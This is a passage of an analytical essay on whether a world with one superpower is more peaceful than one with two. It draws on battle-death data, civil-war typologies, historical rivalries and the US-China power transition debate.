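One intervention often leads to another, so the increase in US interventions after 1990 might partly reflect earlier decisions. In *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention*, Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025) used a statistical model to account for past interventions and several other likely causes, and still found a significant increase. They concluded that having no rival may push the leading state into more disputes, "although not necessarily the system as a whole".

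They had good reason to add this, because their data cover only the United States. If the Soviet Union intervened just once a year during the Cold War, the two superpowers together intervened about as often as the United States did alone afterwards. Once a year seems a modest guess if threats and covert operations are included. The totals also count a show of force at sea and the whole Vietnam War as one intervention each, so they are a poor measure of the harm done.

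### Wohlforth's reply

Wohlforth replied to Monteiro, "Unipolarity is peaceful. The Most Peaceful. Ever. Period." He called Monteiro's percentages "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". He listed several measures of war, including the number of wars, the number of people killed, the chance that a given state is at war, and the size of armies relative to population. He thought the best was probably the chance that any one person dies in organised violence. By all these measures, he wrote in 2012, the world was at its most peaceful since the modern state system took shape in the seventeenth century.

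*Monitoring Trends in Global Combat* (Lacina and Gleditsch, 2005) estimated battle deaths from 1946 to 2002, counting soldiers and civilians killed in the fighting itself. Deaths fell over most of the period, mainly because there were fewer wars between states and fewer civil wars in which foreign troops took part. *The Declining Risk of Death in Battle* (Lacina, Gleditsch and Russett, 2006) examined data since 1900 and found that a person's risk of dying in battle fell significantly after the Second World War and again after the Cold War.

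According to HumanProgress' *Battle Death Rate Is Declining*, battle deaths peaked at 23 per 100,000 people in 1953, fell to about 2 in the late 1950s and rose to about 10 in the late 1960s. By 2016 the rate was about 95 percent below its peak, at a little over 1 per 100,000.

Monteiro knew about this decline but thought it was hard to say how much the number of great powers contributed to it. He suggested that the decline came partly from the American choice to build expensive forces designed to keep casualties low. That may explain why some American wars killed fewer people, but it can't explain a decline in wars that the United States did not fight.

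Our World in Data's *Deaths in state-based conflicts by region* (2026) uses figures from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) before 1989 and from Uppsala University in Sweden afterwards, so its source changes almost exactly when the Cold War ended. The two sources use very similar definitions but may code conflicts differently, which could account for a small difference in deaths between the two periods. The fall from the worst years of the Cold War is much too large to be explained this way.

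### The toll of the proxy wars

Our World in Data (2016) identifies three peaks in battle deaths after 1945: the Korean War, the Vietnam War around 1970, and the 1980s wars in Afghanistan and between Iran and Iraq. Superpowers fought or armed one side in all of these wars, but only some were contests between Washington and Moscow. Both helped Iraq against Iran, for instance.

Death toll estimates vary widely, partly because some include deaths from hunger and disease. The ranges below are rough and cover four wars in which the superpowers backed opposing sides.

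| War | What the superpowers did | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950–53 | The United States fought for the South, and the Soviet Union armed the North and sent pilots | 2 to 3 million |
| Vietnam, 1955–75 | The United States fought for the South, and the Soviet Union armed the North | 1 to more than 3 million |
| Angola, 1975–2002 | The Soviet Union armed the government, and the United States armed rebels | 500,000 or more |
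| Afghanistan, 1979–89 | The Soviet Union fought for the government, and the United States armed rebels | 500,000 to 2 million |

Even the low figures add up to about 4 million deaths. Violence in the four American wars on Monteiro's list killed several hundred thousand people, nearly all of them in Iraq and Afghanistan.

In *The Global Cold War* (2005), Odd Arne Westad argued that superpower aid to competing factions kept many poor countries in an almost permanent state of civil war. Wohlforth cites the book to support the view that rivalry made regional wars far deadlier. A patron could send more arms whenever its side was losing, so neither side ran out of weapons. In September 1987, columns of heavy armour fought at Cuito Cuanavale in Angola, in what some have called Africa's largest conventional land battle since the Second World War. Angola, a poor country, could not have made such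 weapons itself.

Superpower rivalry made these wars larger, but each also had local causes, so some of the deaths might have happened even with only one superpower. Vietnamese communists were fighting French rule before the Americans arrived. Angola's war went on for more than ten years after the superpowers lost interest, because the rebels could sell diamonds and the government oil. In Afghanistan, the rebel groups fought one another after the Soviet-backed government fell in 1992.

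Battle deaths also leave out many people killed by war. *Estimating indirect mortality impacts of armed conflict in civilian populations* covers 193 countries from 1990 to 2017. Countries in conflict averaged 19 battle deaths per 100,000 people a year and had a civilian death rate of 1,273 per 100,000, compared with 962 in countries at peace. War did not cause the whole difference, since poor countries have both more wars and worse health. Still, war could easily have killed more civilians through disease and hunger than through fighting.

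Counting indirect deaths makes the years after 1990 look worse, mainly because of the wars in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Estimates of deaths there between 1998 and 2007 run as high as 5.4 million, though critics think that is much too high. Neither period was clearly worse for massacres outside battle. The genocide in Rwanda killed at least half a million people in 1994, but the Khmer Rouge killed or starved well over a million in Cambodia in the 1970s.

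### Civil wars after the patrons left

Most wars since 1945 have been civil wars, and they changed a great deal when the Soviet Union collapsed. In *International System and Technologies of Rebellion*, Kalyvas and Balcells (2010) sorted 147 civil wars that began between 1944 and 2004 by the weapons each side used in the first year. In an irregular war, the government has heavy weapons such as artillery and armour, while the rebels have only light weapons and fight as guerrillas. In a conventional war, both sides have heavy weapons. In the remaining wars, neither side has them, and poorly armed militias often do much of the fighting.

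| Kind of civil war | Began 1944–1990 | Began 1991–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | 67 (66%) | 12 (26%) |
| Conventional | 28 (28%) | 22 (48%) |
| No heavy weapons on either side | 6 (6%) | 12 (26%) |
| Total | 101 | 46 |

Kalyvas and Balcells argue that the Cold War strengthened both governments and rebels, but rebels more. The Soviet Union and its allies gave rebels weapons and training. Marxism led them to believe that revolution was possible, and the victories in China and Cuba gave them a method. Groups that would once have been too weak to fight a government could keep a guerrilla war going for years.

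When Soviet support ended, many of these groups became too weak to fight, and some countries that had been at risk of guerrilla war stayed at peace. But weak governments also lost their patrons. In Congo-Brazzaville the army fell apart, and party militias called the Cobras and the Ninjas divided up the capital. Where a communist state broke up, as in Yugoslavia, its army split as well, so both sides had tanks and artillery from the start.

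The effect on deaths is therefore mixed. Irregular wars last longer than other kinds, so having fewer of them should save lives. But the wars without heavy weapons tend to have more battle deaths relative to their length.

The effect on the number of civil wars is also mixed. Based on the table, an average of 2.1 new civil wars began each year in the first period and 3.3 in the second. Yet new wars became less common after a peak in 1991, and many old ones ended, including those in El Salvador and Mozambique. By 2008 only five civil wars of this size were ongoing. Earlier studies had found that the end of the Cold War did not change how likely civil wars were to start. Kalyvas and Balcells think this was because those studies combined countries that had become safer with countries that had become more dangerous.

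A second superpower other than the Soviet Union might not have the same effect. The rebels drew part of their strength from an international revolutionary movement, and a rival to the United States without such a movement might arm fewer of them. It might also spend its money on friendly governments, as the Americans mostly did.

Kalyvas and Balcells also point out that the end of the Cold War looked like a disaster in 1992 but a clear improvement by 2005, so they warn against judging an international order by only a few years of it. Their warning applies equally to Wohlforth's 2012 verdict.

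### The rise of the 2020s

Organised violence has become much worse since Wohlforth wrote. According to PRIO, every year since 2013 has been more violent than nearly every earlier year after the Cold War. Battle deaths passed 237,000 in 2022, the highest figure since 1984 (Obermeier, Strand and Berry, 2023, *Trends in State-Based Armed Conflict, 1946–2022*). The war in Ethiopia killed more people that year than Russia's invasion of Ukraine did.

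Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counted 65 armed conflicts involving at least one government in 2025, the most since the count began in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record, compared with two in 2023. Thirteen killed at least 1,000 people in battle, the most since 1992. Organised violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people. At least 94,700 of them died in Russia's war in Ukraine, and about 76,500 were civilians whom armed groups or governments deliberately killed, most of them in Sudan.

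Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, estimates that conflicts involving a government caused about 153,000 battle deaths in 2025. There were more such deaths from 2021 to 2025 than in the previous twenty years combined.

Wohlforth's claim about the number of wars no longer holds, at least if small conflicts count. The number has risen partly because there are more countries. The United Nations had 51 members when it was founded and now has 193. His claim about individual risk has held up better. In a world of about 8 billion people, battle deaths came to roughly 3 per 100,000 in 2022 and about 2 in 2025. Those rates are far below the peaks during the Korean and Vietnam wars, but no better than in the late 1950s.

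Whether these years count against one superpower or two depends on whether and when China became a superpower. If the United States is still the only one, as Brooks and Wohlforth believe, then the quiet 2000s and the violent 2020s happened under the same order, and the number of superpowers explains neither. If China is now one too, as Lind argues, some of the deaths belong to a new two-power period. But deaths began to rise with the civil war in Syria, which had much more to do with the revolts in the Arab world than with China.

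The war in Ukraine also partly fits an exception that Wohlforth made in 1999, when he said his argument applied with less force to quarrels between a middle-ranking state and a weaker one that had no close ties to the leading power. Russia and Ukraine were in roughly that position in 2014, but less clearly so by 2022, when Ukraine was already receiving American weapons. The exception makes the war weaker evidence against his theory, but it also means that a sole superpower offers little protection to countries outside its alliances, including some of those most likely to need it.

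Proxy wars can also occur in a world with one superpower, and foreign backing for rebels has returned since the Soviet Union collapsed. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2025) reported that governments were more often supporting armed groups in other countries, which risks raising the death toll. Some of these governments are regional powers, such as Iran, which has armed the Houthis in Yemen.

### What else changed after 1991

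Many things besides the number of superpowers changed around 1991. Kalyvas and Balcells mention the break-up of multinational states, the end of a worldwide ideological struggle, and a large supply of cheap weapons from the former Soviet republics. World military spending also fell, from $1.1 trillion in the late 1980s to $740 billion in 1997, and international arms sales fell by 55 percent between 1986 and 1995. The United Nations started 20 new peacekeeping operations between 1989 and 1994, more than it had in its first four decades. The wars against European colonial rule, which had killed many people in Algeria, Indochina and elsewhere, had already ended.

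Some of these changes resulted from the loss of a superpower, and others only from the way it was lost. The end of the rivalry allowed the Security Council to agree on more peacekeeping, because Moscow and Washington stopped blocking each other. But Armenia and Azerbaijan fought a full-scale war over Nagorno-Karabakh because the Soviet Union had broken up. If it had stayed together and only stopped competing with the United States, there would have been one superpower and probably no such war. Unipolarity should therefore not be blamed for that war or credited with the end of colonial wars.

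With only two periods to compare, researchers cannot separate these causes. If deaths halve from one period to the next while six things change, any of the six could be responsible. More years of data don't help much, because they only add detail about the same two periods.

Wohlforth suggested comparing conflicts that were as alike as possible except for the number of great powers. India and Pakistan suit this comparison because they have disputed Kashmir under both orders. They fought three wars in the 44 years from 1946 to 1989 and one, at Kargil, in the next 22 years. The rates are fairly close, and Kargil was by far the smallest of the four wars. But both countries had tested nuclear weapons the year before Kargil, which gave them a new reason to keep the fighting small, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having one superpower.

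## Two-power rivalries before 1945 and the statistical tests

Only one pair of superpowers has existed since 1945, and their rivalry ended without a war between them. Copeland, in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), names Athens and Sparta, Rome and Carthage, and France and the Habsburgs as the main two-power orders before the Cold War. All three pairs fought major wars when the two sides were about equal in strength. If these are fair comparisons, the Cold War may have been a lucky exception.

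### Why a declining power may attack

Copeland starts from the fact that no government can be sure what another will want in ten or twenty years. A state that expects to fall behind its rival may therefore decide to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. The temptation is greatest when its leaders expect a deep decline that they can't stop.

Wohlforth's case for one dominant power draws on the ideas of Organski and Gilpin, who expected the rising state to start the war. Copeland objects that a rising state does better by waiting, because it will be stronger later. He finds that Germany started both world wars only after its leaders came to expect decline, and that a declining power brought on each of the seven earlier major wars he studied. In 1914, for example, German generals worried about a Russian rearmament programme due to finish around 1917.

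Copeland argues that when there are several great powers, as in 1914, a declining state will start a major war only if it is much stronger than any other single power, because it may have to fight a coalition. He cites estimates that Germany was almost as strong as Britain, France and Russia combined in 1914, and almost twice as strong as Britain and France combined in 1939–40. When there are only two great powers, a declining state has just one opponent to beat, so it can attack when the two are roughly equal, and sometimes when it is already weaker.

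For example, suppose a state holds half of something worth 100 (all figures here are invented). If it goes to war now, it has an even chance of winning everything and will lose 10 from the fighting whatever the outcome, so war is worth 40 on average. If it waits, it keeps its 50 unless the rival attacks later. By then its chance of winning will have dropped to 20 percent, which makes the later war worth only 10. The state does better to fight now if it thinks a later attack is more than 25 percent likely. With several great powers, the loss from fighting might be 20 instead of 10, because a weakened winner still has to face the powers that stayed out.

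| Chance of winning a later war | Likelihood of a later attack that justifies war now, two great powers | The same, several great powers |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Above 50% | Above 67% |
| 20% | Above 25% | Above 40% |

Waltz could reply that two superpowers watch each other too closely for either to fall far behind through carelessness. That is a fair point about weapons, which a government can build in a few years, but it is less convincing about population or economic growth, which are much harder for governments to change.

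### Athens and Sparta

Athens and Sparta led the Greek resistance to a Persian invasion in 480 and 479 BC. Athens then formed a naval alliance and gradually turned it into an empire whose members paid tribute. Sparta had the best army in Greece and led an alliance of mostly southern cities. The two sides fought from about 460 to 446 BC and then made a peace that was supposed to last thirty years.

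The peace between Athens and Sparta broke down over Corcyra (now Corfu), a neutral island with about 120 warships. Corcyra was at war with Corinth, an important ally of Sparta, and in 433 BC it asked Athens for help. Athens had the largest fleet in Greece but could lose its lead at sea if Corinth captured Corcyra's ships, so it agreed to defend the island. Athenian ships were soon fighting Corinthian ones. The following year the Corinthians urged Sparta to go to war and hinted that they might look for another protector if it refused. The Spartan king Archidamus wanted to spend two or three years raising money and finding ships, but the assembly voted that Athens had broken the peace. A Spartan-led army invaded Athenian territory in 431 BC.

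Thucydides, an Athenian general who wrote the history of the war, thought these quarrels mattered less than Spartan fear. In a translation quoted by the Foreign Policy Research Institute (2017), he called the growth of Athenian power the "real though unavowed cause". His explanation is very close to what Copeland expects. Sparta had no great lead over Athens, its citizen body was shrinking, and Athens had a large income from tribute.

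The debate at Sparta fits less well. Archidamus took the danger from Athens seriously but thought Sparta would be better prepared if it waited. The historian Donald Kagan doubted that Athens had grown much stronger between the peace of 446 BC and the quarrel over Corcyra. The Spartans may have feared a growth in power that had largely stopped.

Wayman, by contrast, does not count fifth-century Greece as a two-power order, because neither Athens nor Sparta could defend itself without its allies. Athens could not let Corinth take Corcyra's 120 ships, for fear of losing its position, and Sparta needed Corinth's wealth. A superpower could lose an ally as large as China and keep its position. In Wayman's view, the weaker partners dragged the leaders into war, much as Austria-Hungary dragged in Germany in 1914, so the case supports Waltz.

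Wayman is probably right that Athens and Sparta were less self-reliant than the United States and the Soviet Union. They also had a much larger neighbor, Persia, which stayed out of their war at first but later paid for the fleet that Sparta used to defeat Athens. Athens surrendered in 404 BC.

### Other old rivalries

Rome and Carthage fought three wars between 264 and 146 BC. James Lacey, who edited a collection of essays on sixteen historical rivalries, describes them as a contest for dominance of the Mediterranean. Carthage lost Sicily in the first war, and Rome took Sardinia soon afterwards. Carthage built a new base of power in Spain, but Rome could call up far more soldiers. In 219 BC the Carthaginian general Hannibal attacked a Spanish city friendly to Rome, and the following year he marched on Italy. If Carthaginians expected Rome's lead to widen, they had some reason to fight then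 rather than later.

The third war had a different cause. By 149 BC Carthage had lost its empire and could not legally fight anyone without Roman permission. Rome attacked anyway and destroyed the city. Some Romans said they feared a Carthaginian recovery, but Rome was in no danger of falling behind. The war is closer to what Waltz feared from an unchecked power.

The rivalry between France and the Habsburgs grew in 1519, when Charles V, who already ruled Spain, the Netherlands and much of Italy, became Holy Roman Emperor. His lands nearly surrounded France. Francis I of France went to war in 1521, and the two dynasties fought on and off until 1559. But the Ottoman Empire was strong enough to besiege Vienna in 1529, and it later allied with France, so there were arguably three great powers.

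Rivalries that stayed peaceful also attract less attention. Egypt and the Hittites, who ruled much of what is now Turkey, fought at Kadesh around 1274 BC and made a treaty about fifteen years later. Perhaps because both were worried about Assyria, they kept the peace until the Hittite kingdom collapsed some eighty years after the treaty. Rome and Persia had often fought each other, but they fought only two short wars between the 380s and 502, so someone studying their rivalry in the year 500 would have thought it fairly safe. Their last war, from 602 to 628, left both so weak that Arab armies soon conquered Persia and took Syria and Egypt from the Romans.

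The result therefore depends heavily on which cases are chosen. The same is true of lists of rising powers such as the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, in which twelve of sixteen rivalries ended in war. Even if Copeland's three rivalries and the Cold War were a fair sample, three major wars in four cases would be compatible with a true rate of war from about 19 to 99 percent.

### Decline during the Cold War

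Copeland finds the same fear of decline in the Cold War. He argues that in each of the main early crises, the state that expected to lose ground began the dangerous phase. In the Cuban missile crisis, both superpowers had this fear at once. By 1962 the United States was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Khrushchev could quickly narrow the gap by placing shorter-range ones in Cuba. Kennedy would suddenly lose ground if those missiles became ready to fire.

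Neither of the two clearest chances for a preventive war led to one. Until 1949 the United States had the only nuclear weapons and knew that its monopoly would end. A few Americans wanted to use the advantage. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace, and the Truman administration disowned the idea. In the 1980s the Soviet Union was falling behind, and it made concessions and let its allies go instead of attacking.

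Copeland's theory is consistent with the Soviet case, because Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 believing that reform could revive the economy. A leader who thinks decline is reversible has less reason to gamble on war. However, the theory is difficult to use for forecasting, because it is hard to know whether leaders think a decline is inevitable until they have acted. Copeland also distinguishes military, economic and potential strength, and most countries are losing ground in at least one of them at any given time.

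Nuclear weapons are a simpler explanation. In the earlier example, a state whose chance of winning would fall to 20 percent had reason to attack if it thought a later war was more than 25 percent likely. That threshold rises to 97 percent if the damage from war is 1,000 instead of 10. Sparta and Carthage could hope to survive a defeat, and for a time both did. Fear of decline is much less likely to justify a war between countries that can destroy each other, unless one of them thinks it can destroy the other's weapons first.

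### Do balances restore themselves?

Older history also bears on how long one dominant power can last. Waltz wrote in 1993 that hegemony had led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". In *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) point out that scholars had based this theory on the history of modern Europe and its worldwide successor. More European cases could disprove the theory, but only cases from other regions could show that it applied there. They therefore brought together specialists on regions that few political scientists had studied, where several states had dealt with one another long enough to form alliances or fight over who would lead.

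They tested the claims that states usually combine against a country that threatens to dominate them and that domination is therefore rare. The table gives the broad outcome in the seven regions they list.

| Region | Period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 900–600 BC | Assyria dominated until Babylon and the Medes destroyed it |
| Greece and Persia | Fifth century BC | A minority of Greek cities drove back a Persian invasion |
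| Mediterranean | Around 200 BC and after | Rome dominated |
| India | 600–232 BC | The kingdom of Magadha came to rule most of the subcontinent |
| China | To 221 BC | Qin conquered its six main rivals |
| Central Mexico | From 1400 | The Aztecs dominated, though some neighbours held out |
| East Asia | 1300–1900 | China was the leading power for most of the period |

One state came to dominate in six of the seven. Some of the other states tried to resist. Qin's rivals formed several alliances against it, but their members distrusted one another, and Qin bribed officials and made separate deals to break the alliances up. It then conquered all six rivals within about ten years. In the Mediterranean, resistance to Macedon helped Rome, which was stronger. Rhodes and Pergamum feared Macedon, so in 201 BC they asked Rome for help. Rome defeated Macedon and eventually ruled all three.

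Kaufman and colleagues conclude that much of what scholars believe about the balance of power does not hold outside Europe. Daniel Nexon, who reviewed their book alongside three other books, agreed in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* that the stronger versions of the theory do not fit the evidence. A weaker version might fit if it claims only that states feel pressure to balance and leaves open whether they succeed.

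This supports the argument by Wohlforth, one of the book's editors, that American dominance could last, but not his argument that dominance is peaceful. Kaufman and colleagues deliberately left aside whether a balance of power leads to peace or war. Qin, Rome and Magadha became dominant by conquering their neighbours and turning themselves into empires, which was not safe for the people they conquered. A sole superpower today could not easily do the same to countries with nuclear weapons.

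East Asia is probably the closest match to the world after 1991, because China was far stronger than Korea, Vietnam and Japan but usually left them to govern themselves. Wars among the four were rare, though Japan invaded Korea in 1592 and China occupied Vietnam for twenty years in the fifteenth century. China also fought repeatedly with the peoples on its northern frontier. Wohlforth and Monteiro could both find support in that record. But China's dominance was regional, and no state before the United States was a sole superpower with worldwide reach.

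### What the statistics measure

Statistical studies avoid picking a few famous rivalries, but their results depend on what the researchers measure. J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey published one of the first large tests in 1972. For every fifth year from 1820 to 1965, they estimated each major power's share of the group's total population, industry and military strength. They compared how unequal the shares were with the amount of war in the following five years. They counted war in nation-months, so a year of war between two countries counts as 24.

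In the nineteenth century there was less war when strength was spread evenly, but in the twentieth there was less when a few powers held most of it. The usual case for an even balance could explain the first result, and Organski's argument could explain the second.

The measure of inequality can't distinguish one superpower from two. If *N* is the number of major powers and *S* is the sum of their squared shares, the index is the square root of (*S* − 1/*N*)/(1 − 1/*N*). It is 0 when all are equal and 1 when one has everything. The index is 0.40 if one power has 52 percent of the total and four others have 12 percent each, and 0.41 if two powers have 40 percent each and three others split the rest equally. If researchers counted only the two superpowers as major powers, the index would drop to 0, the same as for five equal powers.

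Wayman came closer to testing the effect of two superpowers by measuring the two strongest states' combined share of the major powers' total power. He called a period "power bipolar" if that share was more than half. Three-quarters of the wars that began in those periods were small, while three-quarters of the wars that began in other periods were large, including both world wars. The power-bipolar periods made up 66 percent of the time but had 73 percent of the wars. That is about 40 percent more wars per year than in the other periods, although the sample is so small that the difference could be due to chance.

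His definition is also much looser than Waltz's. It covers two-thirds of the years from 1815 to 1965, or about 100 years, and only 20 of those belong to the Cold War. The other 80 or so had at least five major powers by the usual count, but they qualify because the top two held over half of the total. His result is therefore better evidence about unequal great powers in general than about a world with two superpowers.

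Measuring alliances gives yet another answer. Wayman treated major powers as a bloc if each had a defence pact with all the others in the group, and calculated how far such blocs had reduced the number of independent sides. This measure had almost no correlation (0.01) with how strength was distributed. He found that tight blocs were linked to war only in the twentieth century, while in the nineteenth, war tended to follow a loosening of the blocs. Wayman suggests that rising hostility in the nineteenth century may have both made war more likely and led governments to leave their blocs to keep their options open. If so, loose alliances did not cause the wars that followed them, but he had no data on hostility to check this.

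Bruce Bueno de Mesquita found instead that in the twentieth century, more separate groups of states went with more war. Wayman attributes the disagreement mainly to which countries were counted. Bueno de Mesquita included every state and counted the possible pairs of groups. By this method, Finland and Mongolia formed their own group in 1960, which raised the number of pairs from 45 to 55, as much as NATO did.

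Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, questioned the assumption that greater concentration always makes war more likely or always makes it less likely. He found that wars were more frequent at middling levels of concentration than at either extreme. This somewhat resembles Powell's model, in which both equal and very unequal states can be at peace. He also separated the number of major powers from the inequality among them, which the older index had combined.

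Mansfield counted how often wars began, while Singer, Bremer and Stuckey measured the amount of fighting in nation-months. A war in which five powers fight for 50 months adds 250 nation-months but counts as one war. The world wars therefore dominate the nation-month totals but hardly affect the number of wars, which is another reason the results conflict.

The twentieth-century finding that there is less war when power is concentrated depends heavily on a few years. Power was most evenly spread around 1900 and just before the Second World War, and much more concentrated after 1945, so the comparison is largely between the years that led to the world wars and the years when the strongest states had nuclear weapons. Measuring every five years makes the sample look larger than it is, because the measurements from 1950, 1955 and 1960 all describe the same Cold War. The data used by Singer, Bremer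 and Stuckey and by Wayman also end in 1965, 25 years before the United States became the only superpower.

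## The United States and China: moving from one superpower to two

Even if two superpowers are safer than one, the years in which the second catches up may be more dangerous than either. Scholars have little direct evidence, because no country before China had come close to matching a sole superpower. They rely instead on older cases in which a rising state caught up with the strongest of several great powers.

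### When a rising state catches up

Organski and Jacek Kugler set out the main argument, known as power transition theory, in *The War Ledger* (1980). Countries industrialise at different times, so they grow at different speeds, and the leading country can do little to stop another from growing. The leader has arranged trade, alliances and borders to suit itself and its friends. A country that was weak at the time had no say in those arrangements and may want to change them once it is strong. War is most likely when the challenger is both dissatisfied and nearly as strong as the leader. Later researchers often treat 80 percent of the leader's strength as near enough. In Organski and Kugler's own data, the strongest powers fought each other only when one was overtaking another, and then only about half the time.

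Dissatisfaction is meant to explain why some rising powers go to war with the country they overtake and others do not. The American economy overtook Britain's in the late nineteenth century without a war, and Americans had few complaints about a world in which the British navy kept the seas open for trade. Germany, whose economy overtook Britain's shortly before 1914, was much less content. But it is much easier to call a country dissatisfied after it has gone to war.

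Graham Allison popularised the idea in *Destined for War* (2017), which draws on the list of sixteen rivalries, twelve of which ended in war. The four peaceful cases are Spain and Portugal in the late fifteenth century, the United States overtaking Britain, the Cold War, and Germany's rise within Europe since 1990. Allison concluded that war between the United States and China was much more likely than most people recognised, though not inevitable.

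The political scientist Øystein Tunsjø objects, in The National Interest's *Another Long Peace?*, that all twelve wars happened when there were several great powers. The only rivalry on the list between two superpowers was the Cold War, which ended peacefully. Copeland would dispute this, since he treats one of Allison's twelve, France against the Habsburgs, as a two-power rivalry. Even if Tunsjø is right, his argument rests on one case.

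A bigger problem is that such a list is likely to miss peaceful cases, because historians write much more about wars than about one country quietly overtaking another. Suppose 12 of 48 such rivalries had ended in war. Someone who noticed every war but only one in nine of the peaceful cases would list 12 wars and 4 peaceful outcomes, and would conclude that 75 percent end in war instead of 25 percent. Allison counts Germany's rise since 1990 but not China's overtaking of Japan, which happened around 2010 without a war. He also counts Japan's attack on the United States in 1941, although Japan's economy was then less than a quarter the size of America's and was in no position to overtake it.

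### Whether China is already a superpower

Lind assesses China's strength by looking at how strong past great powers were compared with the leading state of their day, whereas most arguments about it focus on whether China has caught up with the United States. Lind starts with a list of great powers from 1820 to 1990 on which historians broadly agree. For each decade, Lind divides each country's economic output, military spending and number of soldiers by the leader's, and treats the middle half of the results as the normal range for a great power.

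Lind also checks whether each measure identifies the countries on the list. GDP per person does not, because small rich countries score well on it and the Soviet Union never did. GDP multiplied by GDP per person, which Beckley recommends, works much better. A larger economy scores higher on this measure, but a country scores lower if its output comes from a huge number of poor people.

| Share of the leading state's figure | Normal range for great powers | Median | China, 2023 |
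|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 17–45% | 27% | 130% |
| GDP times GDP per person | 8–28% | 15% | 36% |
| Military spending | 23–105% | 48% | 32% |
| Military personnel | 88–267% | 175% | 153% |

The 130 percent allows for lower prices in China. At market prices, China's economy in 2023 was about 72 percent the size of America's, according to International Monetary Fund figures that Anne-Marie Slaughter cites in *The Long Unipolar Moment?*

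China is also ahead of the Soviet Union at its peak on almost every measure. Lind puts the Soviet economy at no more than about 44 percent of the American one in one passage and at 37 percent in another. China is behind only on military spending. It spends less than 2 percent of its GDP on defence, while the Soviet Union spent 12 to 14 percent. At the Soviet rate, China would spend about twice as much as the United States does now.

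These thresholds show that China is a great power, but they cannot show that there are only two superpowers. Lind's list for 1950 to 1990 has six great powers, including France, Britain and a very poor China, although nearly everyone says the world had two superpowers in those years. The claim that China is a superpower depends on how far it is ahead of the next strongest countries. No third country passes the thresholds on all the measures. Russia and India come close to the economic thresholds but fall far short on military spending, and Russia has been unable to defeat Ukraine.

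Brooks and Wohlforth focus instead on the gap between China and the United States. In a 2023 reply to their critics, they called the present order "partial unipolarity", as opposed to the "total unipolarity" of the 1990s. They accept that China and Russia are now willing to test the United States and can succeed against small targets close to home, such as Crimea or reefs in the South China Sea. But they argue that even if Russia kept a fifth of Ukraine and China took Taiwan, neither country's international position would change much. During the Cold War, by contrast, Americans worried about Soviet gains that could have shifted the whole balance of power.

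Shifrinson replies that great powers have never been equals. Austria-Hungary and Russia were backward in 1914, yet everyone counts them among that year's great powers. He also points out that American officials argue about which of their commitments in Europe, Asia and the Middle East they can still meet, and that they ask India and Japan for help against China. He thinks they would not need that help if the United States had no rival. By his test, a great power is a state that can influence the leading countries in peace and make a good showing in war. Brooks and Wohlforth answer that Ukraine, Iran and North Korea would all be great powers by that test.

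That answer works against Shifrinson's loose test but not against Lind's, which is numerical and excludes all three. Much of the remaining disagreement is about where to set the cutoff. Safety depends more on whether Chinese leaders think they could win a war near their own coast, and they might think so under either label. A war over Taiwan could also be catastrophic even if the island's fate changed the balance of power little. Robert Keohane, another contributor to the 2023 debate, thinks a war would most likely come from a particular quarrel escalating, as in July 1914, rather than from a change in relative strength.

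The choice of measure also determines when the danger falls under power transition theory, so the theory is not much use as a warning. By GDP adjusted for prices, China drew level in the mid-2010s, and the most dangerous moment may already have passed without a war. At market prices, China has not yet reached 80 percent of the American level, and the danger would come soon. By Beckley's measure, China is much further from 80 percent. It has about 4.2 times as many people as the United States, so its score relative to the American one is 4.2 times the square of its relative income per person. Reaching 80 percent would require an income per person of about 44 percent of the American level, compared with about 29 percent now. If Chinese incomes grew two percentage points a year faster than American ones, that would take about 20 years, which puts the danger in the 2040s.

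Some scholars worry about the opposite problem, that China may have stopped catching up. Beckley and Hal Brands argue in *Danger Zone* (2022) that China's power has peaked and that its leaders may go to war while they still can, as Copeland expects of a declining state. Lind replies that every fast-growing economy eventually slows down, and that China will remain a great power even if it grows by only 1 or 2 percent a year. This is probably true, but it does not remove the danger, because in Copeland's theory the risk of war depends on what Chinese leaders expect. They can wait if they share Lind's view.

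### A rivalry at sea

Tunsjø agrees with Lind that there are two superpowers again, but he doubts that the new rivalry will be as peaceful as the old one because of where it is taking place. In Cold War Europe, two large armies faced each other across a land border in Germany. A Soviet attack would have threatened West Germany's survival within days. Both sides were therefore very careful, because they expected any war there to become general and probably nuclear.

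The United States and China face each other mainly across water. That makes it harder for either to conquer the other's friends, and Tunsjø thinks it may prevent a third world war. But leaders may believe they can keep a war at sea small, because ships can sink and islands can change hands without threatening either superpower's survival. Tunsjø therefore thinks a limited war over sea lanes in East Asia is more likely than a limited war in Europe was.

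This could make the world safer or more dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that a land border carries a 0.1 percent risk of war each year and half of those wars would turn nuclear. Suppose a rivalry at sea carries a 0.5 percent risk, but only one war in ten would turn nuclear. The yearly risk of nuclear war is then 0.05 percent in both cases, but war is five times as likely at sea.

Such a war is most likely over Taiwan, and a war there is unlikely to be small. About 23 million people live on the island under their own elected government. China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan in 1980 but still sells it arms, and has usually left open whether it would fight to defend it. Taiwan has no American garrison like the one in West Berlin, where American soldiers would have been among the first to die in a Soviet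 attack. Chinese leaders therefore have more reason than Soviet leaders did to hope that the United States would stay out.

China could also begin with a blockade rather than an invasion. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy, and the United States would have to decide whether to fire first to break the blockade. It faced a similar choice over Berlin in 1948 and avoided firing by airlifting supplies. Supplying Taiwan would be harder, because it has about ten times as many people as West Berlin had and every ship and aircraft bringing supplies would be within range of Chinese missiles.

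If the United States did fight, its aircraft would probably fly from bases in Japan. China would have a reason to attack those bases, and the United States would have a reason to attack missile launchers on the Chinese mainland. Some Chinese missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so Chinese leaders could mistake such strikes for an attempt to destroy their nuclear forces. Tunsjø is probably right that a war at sea would be easier to start, but it is much less clear that the fighting would stay at sea.

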